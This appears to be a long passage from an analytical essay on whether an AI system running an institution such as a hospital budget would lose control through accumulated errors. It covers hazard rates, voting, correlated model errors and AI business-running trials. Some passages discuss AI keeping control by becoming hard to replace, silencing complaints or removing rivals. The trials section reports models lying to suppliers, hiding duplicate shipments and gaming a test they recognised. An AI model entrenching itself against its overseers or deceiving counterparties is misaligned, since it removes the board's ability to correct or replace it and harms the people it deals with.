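A falling hazard rate makes success more likely on very long tasks and less likely on short ones than a constant rate would. The figures in the right-hand column are unreliable because they extend the curves far beyond the data used to fit them. METR's own curve fits about as well as the Weibull curve but, according to Ord, gives 99% horizons 20 times as long. The data are least informative about success rates of 99% and higher, which a hospital board would care about most.

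### Why different tasks can't reveal the hazard within one task

A deeper problem with reading these curves as an agent's progress through a task is that METR's two-hour and 12-hour tasks are different tasks. Nobody counted failures in the second and twelfth hours of the same task.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard within each task is constant. The agent will complete 73% of one-hour tasks, 36% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. If we read those figures as the progress of one agent through one long task, 27% of attempts fail in the first hour, while between the eighth hour and the sixteenth about 4% of the remaining attempts fail each hour. This apparent steep fall in the hazard comes from the mix of tasks, because almost all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

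Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If tasks differ in difficulty by an unknown multiplier, a Weibull curve with a given *κ* across tasks is compatible with any equal or larger *κ* within tasks. So if the measured *κ* across tasks is 0.6, the hazard could fall, stay constant or rise during a task, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which.

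Under some assumptions, running each task several times helps show whether the hazard changes within tasks. If the hazard is constant, an agent should succeed twice in two attempts at a one-hour task about as often as it succeeds once at a two-hour task. If the pair of one-hour successes is more common, the hazard rises within tasks. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no sign of a falling hazard. The main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one. But when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, rather than estimated, the evidence of a rising hazard disappeared for all ten models in the newer release.

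The test also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task, but Zhao's experiments showed that they can be harder. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had 48, with the first 24 identical to those of a short chain. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short chains and 573 of 800 attempts at the long ones. A second model from a different developer showed a larger effect. The longer lists of numbers in the instructions accounted for most of the difference on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on the other model.

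These were small models doing sums, so the effect may differ in size for an agent running a hospital. Still, the result undermines the simple formula, because it means that *p* is not a fixed property of the system, and the same decision can be more error-prone when it is part of a bigger job.

Zhao brought the error rate back down to that of a short chain by setting steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. Hospital accountants do something similar when they close the books each month and start the next month from a balance they have checked.

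### Errors that a system can recover from

The formula *p*ⁿ gives the chance that nothing ever goes wrong, which is a standard that no ruler meets. If the budget system overpays the pharmacy in May, it can claw the money back in June. What matters then is how often it errs and how long each error takes to put right. Engineers combine the two into **availability**, the share of time for which a system works:

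availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean repair time)

The budget system makes an error every 50 days on average. If each error takes two days to repair, the system is available 50 / 52, or 96%, of the time. It is out of action for about 14 days a year, which is less than many employees take as annual leave.

Repair time has to include the time before anybody notices the error. If an error stays hidden for 30 days, until the monthly accounts come out, and then takes two days to fix, availability falls to 50 / (50 + 30 + 2), or 61%. The system makes as many errors as before, but it now spends more than a third of its time acting on false figures.

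AI agents have a mixed record of noticing their own errors. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, describes agents that lose track of earlier decisions, declare a half-finished job done or drift away from the goal. It also cites evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside information. In the Vending-Bench trials, some models running a simulated vending-machine business never recovered from a misunderstanding.

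An AI system that runs part of an institution can get a lot of information about its errors from outside. Suppliers complain when nobody pays them, banks reject transfers, and nurses call the finance office when the gloves run out. A budget system that receives these signals can find its errors more easily than a model that only rechecks its own arithmetic. If the system cuts off complaints, or leads people to believe that complaining is pointless, it will correct its errors more slowly.

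### How many errors are fatal

No repair helps after a fatal error. With 50 days between errors and two days for each repair, the budget system makes about seven errors a year. If a fraction *f* of them are fatal, its control has a hazard rate of 7*f* a year and a half-life of 0.69 / (7*f*) years.

| Share of errors that are fatal | Half-life of control | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 30 years |
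|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 year | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 years | 50% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 years | 93% | 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 990 years | 99% | 98% |

The system has the same error rate in every row. If one error in 100 is fatal to its control of the hospital, it will probably lose control within a couple of decades, but if only one in 1,000 is, it will probably still be in control after everyone who works there now has left.

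The hazard rate is the number of errors per year multiplied by the share that are fatal, so halving either one has the same effect. A system that makes 70 errors a year, of which one in 10,000 is fatal, lasts as long on average as one that makes seven, of which one in 1,000 is fatal. A system can therefore keep control longer without becoming more accurate if it lowers the fatal share by building reserves, keeping backups or making its decisions easier to reverse.

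Over unlimited time, as defenders of the argument from error can point out, any constant hazard above zero brings the chance of survival down toward zero, and so does a falling hazard that follows the Weibull curve. But if the hazard falls fast enough, the system has some chance of keeping control forever. Suppose the fatal share starts at one in 100, which makes the hazard 7% a year, and then halves every decade as the system learns from its errors and removes its rivals. The hazard then adds up to about 1.01 over all future time, which gives the system a 36% chance of never losing control (exp(−1.01) ≈ 0.36). Continuing errors therefore do not by themselves mean that control must end. However, nothing guarantees that the hazard would fall so quickly, or that it would not rise as the world moved away from what the system had learned.

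Nobody appears to have measured the fatal share for an AI system in charge of an institution, and it must differ greatly between kinds of institution. For a company, the obvious fatal error is one that uses up its money. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American broker Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Investors rescued the firm within days, but the losses ended its independence, and it merged with a rival the following year. A public hospital that overspends by the same proportion is more likely to receive a reprimand and a government loan.

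States seldom cease to exist, but their rulers can lose power by losing wars. Napoleon III surrendered to the Prussians at Sedan on 2 September 1870, and politicians in Paris declared a republic two days later, ending his rule. An AI system that directed a state would likewise have to avoid mistakes that left the state intact but gave somebody else control of it.

Unlike a person, an AI system can be switched off for making a mistake. How bad the mistake has to be depends less on the mistake itself than on what the institution could do without the system. A hospital board that still employs budget analysts might switch the system off after one disastrous quarter, while a board that let them all go may put up with ten. Dependence therefore lowers the share of mistakes that end a system's control, and a mediocre system that has made itself hard to replace may be more secure than an excellent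 one that has not.

Slow repairs make errors more likely to be fatal because they give opponents time to act. If each day of disorder carries a one-in-200 chance that the board permanently takes back the budget, then about one error in 100 is fatal when repairs take two days, and control has a half-life of about ten years. Cutting repair time to two hours would lengthen the half-life to about 240 years.

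### Failures that come together

All of these calculations assume that errors are independent, but the evidence suggests that they aren't. METR runs each task several times, so it can check whether failures are random. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Zhao reports that, in this study, all attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

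When errors come in batches, a perfect record is more likely than *p*ⁿ suggests. Suppose the budget system still gets one decision in 1,000 wrong on average, but its errors come ten at a time because it misinterprets one kind of contract and misprices every example. A batch then begins once in 10,000 decisions on average, and the chance of 1,000 decisions without an error rises from 37% to about 90%.

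The drawback is that when errors do occur, they occur together, and an institution's reserves may cover one error at a time but not ten. Suppose the hospital can cope with three errors in a week, but a fourth would make it fail. If seven errors a year occur independently, a week with four or more happens about once in 1,600 years. If all seven occur in the week after a faulty software update, such a week happens every year. The average error rate and the time needed to repair each error are the same in both cases.

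Errors are likely to cluster. An epidemic or a war forces a system to make many unfamiliar decisions at once and uses up the money and staff time that would normally absorb its mistakes. One misunderstanding can spoil every later decision that relies on it. Hospitals that share a model may all run into its flaws in the same week, when none has staff to lend to the others. Having several systems vote on each decision can reduce errors, but it helps much less if they all fail on the same cases.

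## Building reliable decisions from unreliable ones

The third premise of the argument from error, that an AI system cannot correct its accumulated errors, is false as a claim about every machine with unreliable parts. Mathematicians have known this since the 1950s. A narrower version is still defensible, which is that the part of the system that checks for errors tends to make the same errors as the part that decides. Experiments on language models strongly support this version for some kinds of decision and barely support it for others.

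### Von Neumann's voting machines

Early computers ran on vacuum tubes, which often failed. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how reliable a machine made of such parts could be. His lectures, which appeared in print in 1956, include a calculation close to the argument from error. Suppose a memory cell stores a yes or a no, and in every cycle it has a small chance ε (epsilon) of flipping. After *s* cycles, the chance that it holds the original answer is

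½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^*s*

If ε is 0.1%, the cell is right 57% of the time after 1,000 cycles, and in the long run it does no better than a coin toss.

Von Neumann's remedy was to build three copies of the machine and add a component that outputs whatever at least two of them agree on. This component also fails with probability ε. If each copy is wrong with probability η (eta), and the copies fail independently, the final output is wrong with probability

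ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

where 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. With ε at 1% and η at 10%, one round of voting reduces the error to 3.7%, and two more rounds reduce it to 1.4% and then 1.1%. It can't fall below 1%, because the last component in the chain can always fail. If ε is one sixth or more, repeated voting drives the output towards a coin toss.

To get past the 1% limit, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires and counted the bundle as a yes if at least 93% of its wires carried a signal. As long as the parts fail less than about 1.07% of the time, a wide enough bundle makes errors as rare as the designer likes. This took an absurd amount of hardware for 1952. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a computer with 2,500 tubes would have needed bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. But making the bundles 25%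 wider would have made the computer 1,600 times more reliable.

Unreliable parts can make a reliable machine if the parts are reliable enough and the machine keeps correcting errors as it runs. Gács (1986) stresses the need for continual correction, since stored information decays unless something actively maintains it. The parts must also fail independently. Von Neumann admitted that real failures depend on each other and on the state of the machine. He also warned that a network with feedback could store a mistake and keep repeating it unless the designer kept shuffling the wires in each bundle.

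### Voting until one answer leads

A language model is much easier to copy than a vacuum tube, because software can simply send it the same question again. One efficient rule is to keep asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of any other. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability *p* each time. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, there is a mirror image, with every vote reversed, that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

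1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If *p* is 0.99, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer. Here is what that does to a job of 1,048,575 steps, all of which must be right:

| Lead required (*k*) | Wrong results per step | Average votes per step | Chance of a perfect job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 2.0 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 3.1 | 34% |
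| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

With a required lead of *k* = 3 votes, the job would probably fail. Raising *k* to 4 takes a third more computation and makes success nearly certain. A job a hundred times as long would need a lead only one vote larger.

The hospital's budget system makes 20 decisions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, so it had a 50% chance of making its first error within 35 days. If the software asked the model each question repeatedly until one answer had come up two more times than any other, that period would be about 95 years, for roughly twice the computation.

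The same formula shows that requiring a lead reduces accuracy when a model usually gets a question wrong. If *p* is 0.4, requiring a lead of three cuts the chance of a right answer from 40% to 23%.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which for 20 disks is 1,048,575. When other researchers had earlier asked leading models to list every move, the models usually managed five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

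Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and the next call started from there with no other history. For each move, the software collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because long answers were wrong about one time in ten and short ones roughly one time in 1,000. Discarding these answers also made two votes on the same move less likely to both be wrong.

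The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The great majority needed only the minimum of three votes, though one took 18 rounds.

Dividing the task into small steps was essential. A call that makes 100 moves, each with a 99% chance of being right, gets them all right only 37% of the time, so the software would have to collect many more answers before two complete lists agreed. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formulas, the job's total cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. With one move per call, the cost rises only slightly faster than the length of the job.

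This is a clear counterexample to the third premise as originally stated, because an unreliable model ran for a million dependent steps without human correction. But the task was about as easy as anyone could design. The instructions included the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each position had one right move, and the model received a complete description of the position. Software could check whether two answers matched by comparing them exactly. The researchers knew the solution, so they could measure the model's error rate beforehand and choose *k* accordingly. They acknowledge that a short conventional program solves the puzzle without errors.

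Paying a million invoices from an agreed price list would be a similar job. But nobody knows how to divide the decision whether to close a maternity ward into small steps that each have a right answer, or whether it can be done.

### When the voters share their mistakes

The voting formula assumes that a wrong answer is a random error that another attempt will probably avoid. Suppose instead that on one move in a million the model usually picks the wrong disk. Voting then makes that mistake more likely, and the chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle can't exceed about 35% however large *k* is. If the budget system consistently misjudges one decision in 10,000, its half-life before the first error falls from 95 years to less than one year.

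Statisticians describe this problem with the error correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 if one voter's mistake tells us nothing about whether another is mistaken, and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. When *N* voters have an average correlation of ρ, their average vote is only as steady as that of a smaller number of independent voters. This **effective number of voters** is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

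| Error correlation (ρ) | 3 voters count as | 10 voters count as | 100 voters count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The upper limit is 1/ρ, so a hospital that already has ten copies of a model voting gains almost nothing from another 90.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that when the voters are copies of one model, their errors are correlated because some questions are harder for the model than others. With enough votes, the result converges on the model's most common answer to each question, even if that answer is wrong. Using different models does not make the errors independent.

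*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that the problem may get worse as models improve.

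Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of résumés and job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Part of the difference is legitimate, since any competent recruiter would reject some applicants as poorly suited to the job.

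Combining models looks even less promising for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared probability estimates from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of the answers had probably been in the training data, but removing the suspect questions barely changed the average correlation. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That comparison is shaky, because the human figures come from other research, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, including those who reasoned well and independently. But all three models tended to overestimate the probability of "yes", and averaging their estimates would not have removed that bias.

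In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was true. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded on 50 questions in each of five trials. The market was right 67.6% of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. Increasing the number of agents from five to 40 made no clear difference. In a separate comparison of four small models from different developers, the errors of copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 agents with independent errors.

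Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models rate more highly. In one family of models, this step raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80. Their use of questions from a test built around popular misconceptions probably exaggerates the correlation. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters.

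### Mixed models and opposed roles

Mixing models helps. In the same experiments, the correlation between different models was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters, up from 1.4. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared teams chosen for diversity with equally capable teams. The diverse teams gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but only by 0.2 to 4.3 answers per 100.

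A larger panel can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their combined vote was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes and was no more accurate than the best model alone. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of those errors are debatable.

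Voting is also limited because it can only choose an answer that some model has given. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models predicted. No voting method could therefore have scored above 94.8%.

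Another response is to give agents opposed jobs, as a company does when it separates the clerk who pays a bill from the auditor who checks it. Suppose a budget system and its checker each pass 10% of faulty invoices. If their errors were independent, 1% would get past both. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, 4.6% would, which is still less than half the 10% that either would pass alone.

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system built on this plan. Planning agents write down in advance what an acceptable result must contain, other agents do the work, and critics running on a different company's models can veto it. In one job, the system had to match nine invoices from three suppliers with the expenses in a company's accounts. The critics noticed that invoice numbers, dates and totals were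 missing from the data other agents had extracted, and sent the work back up to four times. The system eventually matched eight of the invoices and reported that payment of the ninth was pending. The developers report that, over 522 sessions, such checks caught more than 90% of errors before users saw them and added 38.6% to the cost. They were evaluating their own product, and their count leaves out any errors that nobody noticed.

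It matters whether the roles come with different information or authority. In Begin and colleagues' market, telling agents to be a sceptic, a statistician and so on reduced ρ from 0.60 to 0.44 but did not clearly improve accuracy. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that assigning voters different reasoning strategies did not help in competition mathematics. In Begin and colleagues' tests, letting ten agents argue raised accuracy to 74% when nine were honest, but accuracy fell to 44% when nine were instructed to mislead, well below the betting market's accuracy. A checking team therefore needs protection from anyone who can choose its members.

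### Checks from outside the model

Unlike another voter, an outside check can pick out a right answer that most models miss, because its result doesn't depend on which answers models tend to give. The clearest example is formal proof, in which a program called a proof checker verifies every step of an argument written in a precise language. If a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 20, a hundred independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one, and the checker will identify it. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice, but a reliable checker could still have found the right answer far more often than the vote did.

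Proving that software meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is correct. A hospital might prove that its payroll software pays every nurse what the specification requires. If whoever wrote the specification forgot the night-shift bonus, the proof will still be valid, but the software will underpay the night staff every month.

Requiring accounts to balance is a weaker check of the same kind. Double-entry bookkeeping records every payment twice, as money leaving one account and as money entering another, so a mismatch proves that something is wrong. But if the budget system orders 500 boxes of gloves when the ward needed 50, and records the cost of 500 on both sides, the books still balance and the check misses the error.

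*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured this weakness in 15 open models, using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and its opposite. If a model accepts both claims, we can tell it made a mistake without knowing which one is true. A model that accepts only the false claim is also wrong, but its answers don't contradict each other. Contradictions exposed between 5% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the data and the method used to read the models' judgements.

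Bank statements and stock counts are better checks than having more models reread the ledger, because they contain information that the budget system did not produce. A porter who finds 450 unexpected boxes in the storeroom has found an error that no amount of rereading would have revealed.

### Decisions with and without an answer

Many of a hospital's administrative tasks have answers that somebody can check the same day. Pay must match contracts, a rota must cover every shift, and an invoice must match the order and the delivery. For this work, voting combined with outside checks can make errors about as rare as the hospital is willing to pay for, so the third premise fails.

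Other decisions can only be checked later. By March the hospital knows whether September's forecast of winter admissions was right. If the system has overestimated by 10% three winters in a row, it can subtract 10% from the next forecast, even if every available model shares the bias. This kind of correction takes years, and it works only if the next winter resembles the earlier ones.

Sometimes the only way to learn whether a decision was right is to run an experiment. A hospital that decides not to buy a scanner does not find out how the scanner would have affected its patients. An AI system that ran 40 hospitals could estimate the effect by giving scanners to 20 of them at random and comparing the results. It could not run such an experiment on a decision it can make only once, such as whether to merge all 40.

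Some decisions have no right answer, such as how much a hospital should spend on pain relief for dying patients and how much on hip replacements. The *p* in the voting formula is undefined for such decisions. If ten copies of a model agree on a split, their agreement shows only what the model tends to prefer. A formal proof would have to start from a statement of what the budget is for, which is what people dispute.

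The third premise is safest for these decisions, since no vote or proof can correct them, but they do little to support the argument from error. If no one can establish that a division of money was an error, the system could go on dividing the money in the same way for years. Patients and staff might still turn against the system because they hated the result, but they could do that just as easily if it gave the same answer every time.

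## Trials in which AI systems ran businesses

The most direct tests of an AI system in charge of an organisation have used shops and small companies rather than hospitals, perhaps because a bank balance gives researchers a score they can agree on. Running a shop involves some decisions that anyone can check the same day, such as which invoice to pay, and others that may never be shown to be right or wrong, such as whether to sell umbrellas or sandwiches.

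Most of these trials measure profit rather than control. A manager who loses money stays in charge as long as somebody covers the losses. Nobody does so in the simulations, so an AI system loses the company when the cash runs out, but in the real shops the owners decide whether to cover the losses.

### One vending machine for a year

In early 2025, language models could often run a simulated vending machine at a profit, but none could do it dependably. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested models on the simple tasks of ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee, in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made money in most runs, yet every model had runs that failed. A model might misread a delivery schedule, forget an order, or enter what the paper calls a "meltdown" loop, in which it pursued something irrelevant and seldom returned to the business.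 The failures didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so lack of memory probably didn't cause them. They fit the argument from error well, since a small mistake went uncorrected until the business failed.

The best recent models no longer seem to have this problem. Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents by having them run businesses, made a harder version of the test called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs its business for one simulated year. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. According to Andon Labs, the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse.

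These were some of the average balances in autumn 2026, over five or six runs per model:

| Manager | Balance after one year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | about $63,000 |

The $63,000 figure is Andon Labs' own estimate, which the research group Epoch AI cites in its description of the test. The best model makes about 26% of that. But the estimate assumes a strong strategy and isn't based on results from people who ran the machine, so an ordinary shopkeeper might make far less. The record score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, it would take almost five years to reach $63,000, but AI progress has often been faster than linear.

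Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, partly because it recognised the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says the model recalled details of the simulated customers from the published paper. It treated a supplier's collapse as a set-up and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to caution. Still, the scores are harder to interpret, because a model that believes its suppliers are fictional may manage them differently from real ones.

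Some models improved their prices by lying. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about a fifth less than it really had. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that Opus had made up. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. A year of dealing with simulated suppliers gives little idea of how a reputation for dishonesty would affect a hospital that has to buy from the same few firms for decades.

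### A software company for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave AI agents more choices than running a vending machine would. Each agent ran a simulated software company that started with $1 million and no customers, and had 500 days to make money. It could set prices, buy advertising, fund research, negotiate with large clients and query a database of 19 tables. It could not see how satisfied customers were or how much they would pay, so it had to infer both from sales, cancellations and social media posts. Customers' tastes gradually changed, the economy rose and fell, and a competitor kept raising customers' expectations. The simulation ended early if the company's cash fell below zero.

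The researchers ran 16 models three times each. At the start of every simulated week, their software wiped each agent's working memory except for its instructions and a file of its own notes. Here are some of the results:

| Manager | Bankrupt runs, out of 3 | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million |
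| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $44,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | none |
| Rule-based baseline | not reported | $15.8 million |

Only the first three models finished any run with more money than they started with, and they went bankrupt in four of their nine runs. Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million at one point, but it finished its only completed run with $33,000.

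The models that survived most reliably did not make the most money. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 lasted all 500 days in every run, but even in their best runs they lost between 63% and 96% of their starting cash. GPT-5.6 Sol made a very large profit in one run and failed around day 190 in the other two. A system that aimed to still be in charge on day 500 would have done better to act like Kimi than like Sol, though an investor might prefer Sol.

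Two of the three profitable companies also had no customers by the end. Claude Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base, then let it fall to zero about halfway through. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420. Only Claude Fable 5 still had a working business in the final week. The score counts only cash on day 500, so running a company down can be a sensible way to raise it, but a manager who had to keep the institution going for ten years couldn't do that.

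The rule-based baseline is a fixed policy, written by hand, that runs without a language model. It keeps prices, usage limits and product tiers constant, spends its advertising and development money on a few groups of customers, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. It beat every model, but Chen and colleagues had chosen it by trying many settings in the simulator and keeping the best one. The AI agents had to learn the market while running the company, as a human founder would. The comparison therefore shows that a very simple policy could have earned more than any agent did, but it doesn't prove that a fixed rule would win in an unfamiliar market. The agents also earned far less than the researchers' rough estimate of the most anyone could earn, which is $2.2 billion.

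The better agents seemed to understand their companies. Each week the researchers asked the agents to forecast their cash four weeks ahead, and in the opening weeks the forecasts from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were much more accurate than those from the weak models. Fable 5 also spent 88% of its development money on the needs of particular customer groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20. Much of the difficulty came from changing conditions, since the task became significantly easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers removed the competitor.

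Results also depended on the software around the model. Fable 5 and Sol both did worse when they worked through their makers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, because they took far fewer steps per simulated day. A model's success in one setup would therefore give a board little assurance about how it would perform in another.

### Eight companies in one market

In CEO-BENCH, each agent faced a scripted competitor. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies in the same market for 500 simulated days. Each company started with $500,000 in cash and had its own AI manager, though in some markets a fixed rule ran one of the companies instead. Nine line-ups of managers, each tested in three economic scenarios, made 27 markets and 216 company results, or 24 for each manager. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus its starting value.

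| Manager | Average score | Bankruptcies, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | −$47,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | 9 |

Three models beat the fixed rule here, although Qwen's small profit turned into a loss in some repeat runs. Newer models can't fully explain the difference from CEO-BENCH, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies and went bankrupt in two of three runs there but in none of 24 here. The fixed rules also differed. Yan and colleagues selected theirs in simulated markets with nine companies and then used it in markets with eight, so it may not have been the best rule for those markets. Whether an AI manager can outperform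 a fixed rule seems to depend heavily on the market and on how much work went into the rule.

Most of the companies that lost money did not go bankrupt. Of the 216 companies, 145 finished with a loss but only 16 went bankrupt, so at least 129 had lost money and were still trading on the last day. Gemini 3.8 Flash never went bankrupt, although it lost more than twice as much on average as the fixed rule.

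A manager's results also depended on its rivals. Claude Sonnet 5 did about $196,000 worse, on average, when GPT-5.6 Sol was in the market than when the fixed rule took Sol's place. Sonnet spent more on development and innovation when Sol was there, which may be part of the reason. By contrast, when GPT-6 Astra replaced the rule, the eight companies together lost about $467,000 less. Yan and colleagues' accounts suggest this was because Astra's rivals cut their spending by more than their revenue fell. The same system could therefore look secure in one market and fail in another with no change in its abilities.

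Astra had no bankruptcies in 24 runs, but 24 is too few to rule out a bankruptcy risk as high as about 12% per 500 days, which would give it a 40% chance of lasting ten years. The runs also aren't fully independent, because they share three economic scenarios.

### Shops with real customers

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs restocked it. The trial had only one shop and no human shopkeeper for comparison.

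Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop run by the AI system Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When one of them pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

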